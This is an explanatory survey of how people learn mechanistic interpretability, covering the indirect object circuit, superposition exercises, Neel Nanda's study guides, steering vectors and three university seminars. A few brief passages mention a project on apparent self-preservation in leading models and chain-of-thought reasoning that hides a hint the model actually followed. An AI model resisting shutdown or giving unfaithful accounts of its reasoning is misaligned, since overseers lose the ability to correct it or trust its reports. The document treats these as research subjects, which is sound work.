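| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | End of the prompt | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
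| Name mover | End of the prompt | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | End of the prompt | Mainly "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | End of the prompt | Varies from head to head | Takes over if the name movers fail |

Induction heads normally predict the next token, but in this circuit the later heads use their output mainly as a pointer to the position of the first "John". A student who knew only the textbook description of an induction head would have misread this role. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information, the logit difference fell almost as far as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Altering the name while keeping its position had little effect.

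Wang and colleagues tested the circuit of 26 heads by replacing every other head's output with its average on the prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit retained 87 per cent of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model, so a high score on this test can't show that a circuit is complete.

As a stricter test, they disabled the same heads in both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. These agreed when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the results differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original effect. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

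A successful prediction is better evidence that the explanation captures something real. If the model rules out the wrong name because it occurs twice, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues repeated the right name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. With "John" in the extra sentence instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

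McDougall found that the paper required many variants of path patching, some complicated, so he started the exercises on the method with the simplest, which patches from a single component to the final state. Most of his own programming was building the other variants and combining them in a function that reproduces the paper's chart of how much each head in the circuit contributes.

### Worked exercise: how much of a dimension a feature gets

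The superposition exercises use a network small enough to calculate by hand. It compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. With two features, one dimension, $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the features point in opposite directions. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, then $h = 0.8$, and the network correctly returns 0.8 for the first and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for the second. If the second feature is also present, at 0.5, then $h = 0.3$, and the network returns 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. The arrangement works well only if the two features rarely occur together.

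Feature dimensionality measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. The numerator is large if the network represents the feature strongly. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including the feature itself, extends along the same direction. For the two opposite features,

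$$D_1 = \frac{1^2}{(1 \times 1)^2 + (1 \times (-1))^2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and $D_2$ is also 1/2. A feature at right angles to all the others would score 1. For the pentagon described earlier, with five features of equal length in two dimensions, the denominator is $1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ = 2.5$, so each feature scores 2/5. In both arrangements the scores add up to the number of dimensions available, one for the pair and two for the pentagon. In larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features tend to gather at particular fractions like these, so the scores reveal the geometry even when there are too many dimensions to draw.

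In Anthropic's notebook, this calculation was hidden inside a plotting function. McDougall thought the idea was worth understanding in its own right, so he made it a separate exercise. His first version of the exercise set had followed the notebook closely, with a few lines removed from each block for students to fill in.

Students then train a sparse autoencoder on the same toy model's activations to test whether it recovers the five features they know are there. At first, some of the autoencoder's directions never become active. Students learn to reset these during training, and the autoencoder then finds all five features. They then move on to an autoencoder for a language model, where they have no list of true features for comparison. One of its features responds to opening brackets after code for Django, a web framework.

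### What guided replication trains

Students who finish these exercises have practiced turning an equation into code and designing an intervention that isolates one path through a model. They have also followed a complete investigation from the output back to the early layers, with a control at many of the steps. They would learn much of this more slowly if they replicated the paper on their own, because a mistake in the first function might not show up until the final plot looked wrong. The exercises include a test after each function, so students find such a mistake immediately.

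The tests exist because McDougall already knows the answer. He has said that a student's position isn't totally different from his own during the replication, which seems right for the programming. But he had to decide how to divide the work into steps, which the student is given. Before that, Wang and colleagues had decided which behaviour to study, which names to put in the counterpart prompts, and whether to measure the logit difference or plain accuracy. The student also knows from the start that the task has a circuit worth finding. A researcher with a new question doesn't know that, and has no test to distinguish a surprising result from a bug.

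Reproducing a famous result has also become weaker evidence of skill, because a correct description of the circuit, from a model or a student, may show only familiarity with the paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads, and refers to the published work as its source. The answer credits that work to Anthropic, although most of the team was at Redwood.

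McDougall has added some less structured exercises. In one from the 2026 release, students get a failed steering experiment and have to find out what went wrong inside the model. In the set on deep double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again, the only task is to replicate the paper. Students get plenty of guidance, but the set doesn't divide the work into functions.

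Participants get most of their freedom in the final week. In 2023, one project looked for the source of a wrong goal in a network trained to solve mazes, and another traced how information moves between positions in long prompts. Both had mentors, and several participants continued their projects long after the programme ended. For the October 2026 iteration, ARENA suggested applying path patching to other circuits or improving the method. It would support participants' own projects if they were well scoped, but strongly encouraged participants to spend the week replicating a paper.

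## Self-study guides: from Anthropic's exercises to Neel Nanda's three stages

People who can't spend five weeks in London can do ARENA's exercises at home, but then nobody tells them which ones to skip or when to stop. Several researchers have published guides for these learners. The earliest material of this kind contains no code.

### Writing the weights by hand

In 2021 Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a set of exercises on Transformer Circuits, the site where they post their work. Readers write the weights of attention heads by hand instead of training them. The researchers had found this a good way to check that they understood transformers down to the individual parameters.

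The first exercise starts from the observation that small transformers often have several heads that attend to the previous token but none that attends to the token before that. The reader has to get information from two tokens back using only two previous-token heads, one in each layer.

The residual stream in the exercise has 16 dimensions, numbered 0 to 15, and each head can carry four numbers. A head's value matrix $W_V$ selects what it reads from the token it attends to, and its output matrix $W_{out}$ determines where it writes the result. Many answers work. In this one, dimensions 8 to 15 start out empty:

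1. Head 1 reads dimensions 0–3 of the previous token and writes them to dimensions 8–11 of the current one.
2. Head 2 reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 of the previous token and writes them to dimensions 12–15.

Before head 2 runs, head 1 copies dimension 0 of each token into dimension 8 of the next token. Suppose three tokens in a row have the values 5, 2 and 7 in dimension 0. After the first layer, the second token has a 5 in dimension 8. Head 2 copies that 5 into dimension 15 of the third token, which now holds a number from two tokens back.

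The reader then multiplies each head's matrices to get $W_{net} = W_{out}W_V$, which describes everything the head moves. The product $W^2_{net}W^1_{net}$ describes what passes through both heads, and it contains a single 1, in row 15 and column 0. Together the heads can carry eight numbers, seven from one token back and one from two tokens back. Anthropic's researchers call the combination a virtual attention head, and a reader who looked only at where the two heads attend would miss it.

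In the other exercises, the reader builds an induction head in two ways, using either the mechanism taught at ARENA or pointer arithmetic. In pointer arithmetic, if the text contains "lamp seven" and later ends with "lamp", a first head finds the earlier "lamp" and copies its position instead of its content. If the model encodes position $n$ as the point $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, rotating it by the angle $\alpha$ gives position $n+1$. A second head applies this rotation in its query, so it attends to "seven".

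The exercises don't involve a trained model, so they can't show which mechanism a real model uses. Neel Nanda later put that question on a list of research problems for beginners, asking readers to look for pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 small.

### The first guides and the 200 problems

Nanda wrote his early guides for people who overestimated how much they needed to know. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Smith, lists linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, and enough PyTorch to run a linear regression on a GPU. It is stricter about transformers, because interpretability researchers can't treat the model as a black box, as researchers can in most machine learning. Nanda and Smith want readers to fill in a template notebook, without copying and pasting, until it becomes a working GPT-2.

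Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* followed in December 2022. He attached a test to most steps, such as understanding 80 per cent of the solutions in McDougall's tutorial on induction heads. After that, the reader could choose to replicate and extend a paper, read around the field, or work on an open problem. For a weekend hackathon, he condensed this into the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which has readers start on a problem after watching one video and looking at some sample code.

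The problems came from *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Nanda began publishing the same month. He sorted them into nine areas and rated their difficulty from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks, a B problem several weeks, and a C problem perhaps a two- or three-month internship. A D problem was a rough idea that someone would first have to turn into a project.

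Jay Bailey copied the list into a shared table, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could record what they were working on. Six of the seven beginner problems on algorithmic tasks, such as training a small transformer to sort a list and working out how it does so, have an entry for finished or current work. Only one of the 23 problems on toy language models does. The algorithmic problems were easier, since nearly all the toy language model problems were rated B or harder. They also have a known right answer, which may matter more to someone working without a supervisor. The table leaves out anyone who never reported their work, so it gives only a rough idea of what beginners chose.

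In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended the list as a source of problems, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders. In September 2025 he wrote that incremental research on sparse autoencoders was at the tail end of a fad. He also advised against further work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, the area with the most beginners in Bailey's table. The 2021 exercises remain more relevant, since language models still use attention heads.

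### The three stages

In September 2025, Nanda published an updated guide that added a timetable to the reading list. By then he ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, as Wiblin (2025) reports, had stopped hoping that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

The first stage lasts a month at most, by which he means about 200 hours of work. The reader writes a transformer from scratch, learns a software library for experiments on models, and gets a rough idea of the literature. ARENA's exercises supply most of the practice, and Nanda marks which of them to skip. He counts four techniques as essential:

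- activation patching
- linear probes
- using a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained
- finding the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or feature.

Readers should be able to code each of these on GPT-2 small, with as much help as they like, and explain how it works. Steering vectors are optional, as is direct logit attribution, which applies a version of the logit lens to a single component's output. Nanda also wants readers to try methods that don't use the model's internals, such as changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. A project he supervised on apparent self-preservation in leading models needed only these methods.

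The second stage consists of throwaway projects of one to five days each, for two to four weeks. One suggestion is to replicate, on a newer model, the truth probes that ARENA also teaches, and try to break them. Another is to take a model trained to keep a secret word and find the word by as many methods as possible. Readers don't need a plan, but they should try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Once they have a hypothesis, they spend five minutes listing ways it could be false and design experiments to test them. Each project ends with at least an hour's review of what went wrong.

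In the third stage, the projects become sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, readers drop the project unless it is going very well, so only promising ones grow into long-term research. They also start to generate their own ideas, compare their methods with strong alternatives and write up their results for the public.

Nanda orders the skills by how soon a learner finds out whether an attempt worked.

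| Time to feedback | Skills | Main stage for practising them |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Second |
| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck | Second |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up on a project | Third |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | Third |

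A beginner who lacks one of the slow skills should work around it, for example by extending a published paper instead of inventing a project. This makes sense if people learn mainly from the number of attempts they can check. *A Model of Research Skill*, which draws on interviews with several researchers, also says that research gives poorer feedback than programming. Nanda was one of them, however, so this support is not fully independent.

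The ordering has a weakness, which Nanda partly acknowledges. Learners find out immediately when their code crashes, but nothing alerts them when a plot seems to support a false conclusion. Nanda classes spotting such illusions as a slow skill, and writes in *My Research Process* that "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside." A learner could therefore finish a dozen quick projects and produce results faster without getting better at questioning them.

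### Worked exercise: a happiness vector

Although steering is optional, Nanda sets an exercise on it for the first stage. The reader has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model such as GPT-2 small, and saves the residual stream at a middle layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(x_i^{\text{happy}}) - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(x_i^{\text{sad}}).$$

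Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, for instance the average over its tokens. Nanda tells readers to leave out the first token, whose activation is often abnormally large. The reader then adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text. A second language model rates how happy the text seems, and this rating should go up.

For a version small enough to do by hand, take activations with two dimensions and two prompts of each kind. The numbers are invented.

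| Prompts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (3, 1) and (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Sad | (1, 2) and (1, 4) | (1, 3) |

The steering vector is $v$ = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). An activation's dot product with $v$ measures how far it lies in the happy direction. The sad average scores 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0, and the happy average scores 4 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 10. A new prompt with the activation (2, 2) scores 4.

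Adding $v$ once moves the new state to (5, 1), which scores 14, above the happy average. A strength of 0.6 gives (3.8, 1.4), which scores 10. A strength of 4 gives (14, −2), which scores 44. No prompt in the example produced a state anything like that, and a real model pushed that far may write nonsense. This is why Nanda tells readers to try many values of $\alpha$.

The −1 in the second dimension may have nothing to do with mood. If the sad prompts were longer, $v$ would also include a difference in prompt length. A higher rating alone can't rule this out, so the exercise needs a control, such as a random vector of the same magnitude. Elsewhere in the guide, Nanda describes a case where such a control mattered. RMU is a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and its developers believed that it relied on a meaningful steering vector. Later work found that the vector was so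 large that it broke the model, and that a random one worked just as well. A researcher who wants other people to use a steering vector should also show that it works better than asking for cheerful text in the prompt.

Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals. He puts steering for the sake of control, such as making a model sound happier, in a separate category. In 2022 he defined the field more narrowly, as reverse engineering neural networks. The new definition is close to what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the broad technical sense. When a reader asked whether "mechanistic" still implied a causal explanation, Nanda replied that the meaning had drifted and that he now treats rigour and the use of internals as separate questions.

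### Research taste and mentors

The slowest skill in Nanda's table is part of what researchers call taste. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah says that taste, the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them, is probably harder to develop than technique. Nanda uses the word more broadly, for every project decision that has no obvious right answer, including which odd result to follow up. By his definition, a student can practise some of it within days.

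Choosing problems is harder to practise, because testing an idea properly can take months. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) suggests collecting more feedback, even if its quality is lower. A student can list ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, or see how one of their own ideas turns out when someone else publishes work on it. Nanda builds on this by having students rate their ideas before they see the mentor's scores, then discuss the largest disagreements. They can also stop after a paper's introduction and predict its methods and results.

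These exercises train a student to agree with a mentor or with published papers, either of which may be wrong. Olah tries to correct for this by asking readers where their research community's taste has failed in recent years. Nanda warns that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that suits another field.

Nanda still considers a good mentor one of the biggest advantages a beginner can have, and when he began supervising, he was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can suggest a first project, point out standard comparisons and earlier work, look for flaws in the results and press the student to abandon a failing idea. To find one, he advises writing to papers' first authors instead of famous senior researchers, and asking to talk about their work before asking for supervision. He also recommends mentoring programmes, especially MATS, where he says newcomers to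 the field can often publish a top conference paper within a few months. He uses the same guide to recruit for his own MATS group, whose members go through a selection process, so their results may not be typical of what other readers would achieve.

### Whether to read first

Nanda thinks that many beginners, particularly academics, make the mistake of reading papers for months before they write any code. Working on a project shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter and gives them a reason to remember what they read. He still wants them to skim widely and study at least one paper in full during the first month. He bases this advice on his experience of supervising more than 20 papers, and he offers no comparison with students who read first.

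Olah gives some support for reading first when he calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes" for research taste, but in the same passage he warns against waiting for a brilliant insight before doing any practical work. The older community's complaint about reinvented tools is a better reason to read first, and Nanda lists accidentally repeating published work as a common mistake. A student who trains a probe without having read about random-label controls may not think to run that control.

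The field changes so quickly that a newcomer can spend weeks reading about a line of research that its leading figures have already left. Nanda recommends a recent review that helps with this, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. He warns, however, that opinionated researchers wrote their own sections and often disagree.

Whether to read or code first depends mostly on how much time a bad first project would waste. A programmer who wants to find out whether the work suits them would lose a few days, and Nanda told one such reader that a weekend project would teach them more than a lot of reading. He made an exception for people mainly trying to judge which research would do most for AI safety, for whom the key recent papers in each area are valuable. A doctoral student about to commit a year to one question also has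 good reason to read for a month first, because finding out late that someone has already answered it would waste far more time. Researchers from neighbouring fields are probably better off coding early, because they already know how to read a paper and have less practice with a model's activations.

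## Paper seminars at Boston University, Maryland and Tel Aviv

Nanda tells beginners to start coding before they have read much. Graduate seminars give priority to reading, though students also run their own experiments. Three such seminars started in autumn 2025 at Boston University, the University of Maryland and Tel Aviv University. Their instructors covered many of the same methods but began their courses very differently.

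### Boston University: six weeks before the first circuit

Aaron Mueller's seminar in Boston met twice a week from 2 September. Its theme was mechanistic interpretability, but students spent most of the first six weeks on older ways of explaining a model. Of the 13 papers Mueller assigned in that time, only one dates from after 2019.

The first was the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues on back-propagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a network's error, so that training can adjust the weights. The next class covered saliency maps, which use almost the same calculation, except that the weights stay fixed and the researcher computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the output.

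Gradient-based saliency maps can be badly wrong, which is why the third week included integrated gradients. For example, the output of the model $y = \min(x, 1)$ rises with its input up to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives the input a score of 0, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input, and multiply the average by the distance between them. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the input's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

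Mueller then moved from the input to the training data, with a class on influence functions, and then to the model's internals. Students read a causal study of gender bias in the fourth week, followed by papers on attention and probing. They began circuits on 16 October with the paper on indirect object identification, and went on to induction heads, model editing and sparse autoencoders. In mid-November the class read Cynthia Rudin's argument that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining black boxes.

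Students led 20 of the classes. A panel of four presented the paper and ran the discussion, and the rest of the class asked questions. Everyone had to submit a reaction to the reading by midnight before class, and a missing reaction scored zero. Presentations and discussion made up half the grade. The other half was a research project for teams of two or three:

| Milestone | Due | Points out of 100 |
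|---|---|---|
| Two-page proposal | 2 October | 7 |
| Revised proposal | 16 October | 3 |
| Midway report | 13 November | 10 |
| Poster | 9 December | 10 |
| Final report | 18 December | 20 |

Teams had to submit a project proposal two weeks before the first class on circuits and a revised proposal on the day of that class, so a team that wanted to study a circuit had to read ahead. Mueller gave feedback between the two deadlines, and teams could still change direction after the midway report. In the final report, they had to describe what didn't work and guess why.

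### The dispute over attention as explanation

On 30 September, the Boston students read a paper on interpreting the attention heads of BERT, an early transformer. Two days later, they read a critique of using attention as an explanation and a reply to that critique.

The networks in the dispute were mostly LSTMs, which are recurrent networks. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, in this case in both directions, and produces a state $h_t$ at each word. A single attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights sum to one, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the states:

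$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of trained weights and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the text and treated the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that it is unsafe to read attention weights as an explanation of a model's prediction. They tested whether the weights agree with other measures of which words matter, and whether different weights lead to different predictions, since both should be true if the weights explain the prediction.

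For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with one based on gradients and another based on how much deleting each word changed the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients agreed at about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the LSTM lowered the agreement because its state at one word can depend on every other word, so a high weight on the state at "waste" may not be a high weight on the word itself. The same caution applies to transformers, since attention moves information between positions.

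In the second test, they kept the states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste". The search found weights that were highest on "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

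An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the states at "waste", "of" and "time" each reflect the whole review, so that their scores $\theta \cdot h_t$ are −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is −4.515 and the prediction is 0.011. Swapping the weights on "waste" and "time" gives a total of −4.685 and a prediction of 0.009. The heat map now highlights "time" instead of "waste", but the model still gives the review about a one per cent chance of being positive.

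Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes. A few words in these records probably determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. A model computes its attention weights with a layer trained alongside the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests, all on LSTMs.

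They first fixed the attention weights so that every word counted equally, and retrained the model. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because a model that hardly needs attention is of little use for testing whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention was contributing to the model's performance there.

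Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The attention weights stayed much the same across models for short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that an adversary could also change the weights for those patients.

The third test answered their own objection. They trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending elsewhere, by minimising

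$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original's, the second measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in attention counts. On long film reviews, the new model matched the original's F1 while its attention diverged by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different weights can support the same predictions, although their method exaggerated how easily this happens.

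Lastly, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a much simpler classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. If two sets of weights are equally good explanations, they reasoned, both should help this classifier equally. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
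| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat both equal weights and the weights the simple classifier learned itself. On film reviews, the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights. They did as well as the originals only on anaemia, where they were closer to the original attention.

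This is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence that the LSTM made its prediction because of them, since the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. Students who know that a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use should recognise the same problem here.

#### The outcome

Neither paper fully refuted the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached its output. They thought anyone looking for a single faithful account in attention weights should be cautious given their results, but that the results did not invalidate work aimed at plausible accounts. Jain and Wallace had conceded that a prediction may have several explanations and that gradients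 are not the ground truth.

Later papers drew different lessons. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that researchers who want to know which input words mattered use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose, instead of attention. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran the kind of human study that the 2019 papers lacked. They tested how well attention-based explanations increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agrees with feature importance, and got a negative result. This doesn't settle the original question, because a faithful explanation of a bad model ought to lower trust. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged the debate "unlikely to be resolved soon".

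Two weeks after this class, the Boston students read Wang and colleagues' paper on the name mover heads, which supports its account with path patching and a copying test as well as attention patterns. A student who has read the dispute can see why the extra experiments were necessary.

### Maryland: explanations beyond the model's internals

Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the reply, taught the University of Maryland's *CMSC848R* (2025) and placed attention much later than Mueller did, in the ninth week, after circuits. The course opens with background on language models, a class on analysing their behaviour from the outside and two classes on training data. Students then spend about six weeks on internals, from probing and patching to neurons, sparse autoencoders, circuits and the recall of facts. The last part covers written explanations, training dynamics, unlearning, steering and safety.

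The abstract of a University of Maryland talk, *Interpretability as the Inverse Machine Learning Pipeline*, makes the connection between these topics clearer. Developers start with data, train a model and observe its behaviour. The talk goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to internals, then to training dynamics, and finally to the data, with the aim of building better training sets. The course covers the same stages but gets to the data earlier. If a model repeats a false claim, a Maryland student could ask which documents it learned the claim from, as well as which MLP layers retrieve it.

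TRAIS Lab's *Data Attribution Reading Group* (2024) defines training-data attribution as measuring how individual training examples influence the model trained on them. Wiegreffe spent one class on contributive methods, which look for the examples that shaped an output, and one on corroborative methods, which look for documents that support the output, whether or not they helped produce it. Cherian's *Data Attribution* gives citation generation as an example of a corroborative method.

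Contributive methods have trouble with redundancy, a problem students will meet again with circuits. Suppose a classifier is right 50 per cent of the time without either of two duplicate examples, and 80 per cent of the time with one or both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test scores each at zero, although together they add 30 points. Data Shapley, one of the methods Cherian describes, averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. The first duplicate added contributes 30 points and the second contributes none, so each scores 15. In a circuit, a backup head hides the importance of a name mover much as one duplicate hides the importance of the other.

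Retraining a language model to test every possible omission from its training data would take an infeasible amount of computation, so influence functions estimate an example's effect from gradients. A University of Cambridge lecture, *Cambridge XAI MPhil L193 2025 Lecture5* (2025), presents a version that divides an example's influence among the model's layers, which connects the training data to the model's internals. According to *Training data attribution examining its adoption and use*, the tools are not yet efficient and accurate enough for the largest models, and companies may not disclose the training data for those models. The estimates may also be wrong. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that retrace a model's training run and notes that researchers use them widely despite little analysis of their errors.

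Two November classes dealt with the faithfulness of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. As in the attention dispute, an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model may follow a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, yet write a tidy derivation that never mentions the hint. The Boston students also discussed how to evaluate written reasoning, but only because they chose the topic for their last regular class.

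Maryland students present in larger blocks than Boston students. Each student presents twice, in a group of two or three, according to the course's instructions, *Student Presentations*. A group usually covers three papers in 45 minutes, then leads a discussion for the rest of the 75-minute class. Groups are supposed to connect the papers instead of giving separate talks. Members normally share one grade and send in their slides two days ahead for feedback. Each student also does a project, usually in a group, with an intermediate report in November and a final report in place of an exam.

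The Maryland seminar assumes more knowledge than Boston's, which recommended prior courses but required none. According to *Spring 2026* (2026), a teaching page on Wiegreffe's website, students need a deep familiarity with transformers and how they are trained. University of Maryland (2026) listed the seminar again for autumn 2026.

### Tel Aviv: from the parts of a transformer to the whole

Mor Geva and Daniela Gottesman built their course around the model's architecture. After a refresher, a week on probing and a week on other ways to inspect representations, students study attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons. In the title of the week on neurons, Geva and Gottesman ask whether neurons are the right unit. The next two weeks suggest that they often aren't, since students move on to sparse autoencoders and other ways of finding features, and then to methods for describing what a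 feature means.

The next topics concern how the parts work together. Students study circuits, then binding, which is how a model tracks which property belongs to which thing when a text mentions a red cup and a blue box. They then study how facts are recalled and edited, and finally how such mechanisms form during training. Each explanation uses parts that students have already examined. The course leaves out most of what Boston taught in September and has no week on saliency or training data. Of its 22 main papers, 20 date from 2022 or later.

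Students have two main papers a week, with optional extras. For the first five weeks, up to MLP layers, they also have a coding notebook with a published solution. The later topics have no notebook, and the course ends with project presentations.

Geva and Gottesman want the class to work like a research group, so they assign roles in the first session. One of their models was the format that Jacobson and Raffel describe in *role playing seminar* and had used in four courses on computer graphics and deep learning. Students all read the same paper, each for a different purpose, and change roles from class to class. In the usual seminar, one student summarises the paper while the others listen passively, and someone who hasn't read it can still ask a generic question, such as how efficient the method is.

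| Role | Task | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewer | Write a full conference review and recommend acceptance or rejection | Judging evidence |
| Archaeologist | Find one older paper that influenced this one, and one newer paper that cites it | Placing work in a literature |
| Academic researcher | Propose a follow-up that only this paper makes possible | Generating ideas |
| Industry practitioner | Pitch a product that uses the method | Telling what is ready for use |
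| Hacker | Program a small version and demonstrate it | Building a prototype quickly |
| Private investigator | Look into an author's background and motives | Seeing how projects come about |
| Social impact assessor | Look for benefits and harms that the paper leaves out | Thinking beyond the technical result |

The hacker's task takes the most time, so it counts double, and each student does it once a term. The roles also lead to arguments, for instance when two reviewers disagree about whether to accept a paper. If everyone agrees, the instructor can take the other side.

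Some roles did not work. Jacobson found that students in an earlier version of the impact role predicted much the same disasters whatever the paper was about. Raffel merged it with the practitioner's role, and most students then gave little serious thought to harms. His students also told him they wanted to hear his opinion more often. Both instructors thought the discussions went much deeper than those in ordinary seminars. They admit, though, that graduate students who choose an advanced course are a favourable group to test this on, and because both instructors marked generously, the grades are weak evidence of how much anyone learned.

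The other model for Tel Aviv was Jia's course at USC, which dropped the hacker role and added a "concluder", who had to explain how the day's papers disagreed and which side was more convincing. That would be a good assignment for the two papers on attention.

### What students gain from meeting older methods first

Mueller's order might seem to delay the subject students came for. The week in which each course first reached a topic suggests otherwise:

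| Topic | Boston | Maryland | Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2 | – | – |
| Training-data attribution | 4 | 3 | – |
| Attention | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Probing | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Circuits | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The Boston seminar was the first of the three to reach circuits. It made room for the older methods by spending less time on the model's parts. Its students had no separate classes on MLP layers or single neurons, and they studied sparse autoencoders mainly through one paper on circuits built from autoencoder features. Tel Aviv students spent four weeks on those subjects, so they were probably better prepared to explain what a particular component does.

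Boston students had more practice in judging whether an explanation is any good. The questions in the attention dispute apply almost unchanged to newer methods: whether the model needs a component at all, how much the result would vary between two training runs, and whether the model could ever produce the state that the experimenter has forced on it. The last question is the basis of Zhang and Nanda's doubts about adding noise in activation patching. A student who had read Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwritten attention weights would have had reason to share those doubts.

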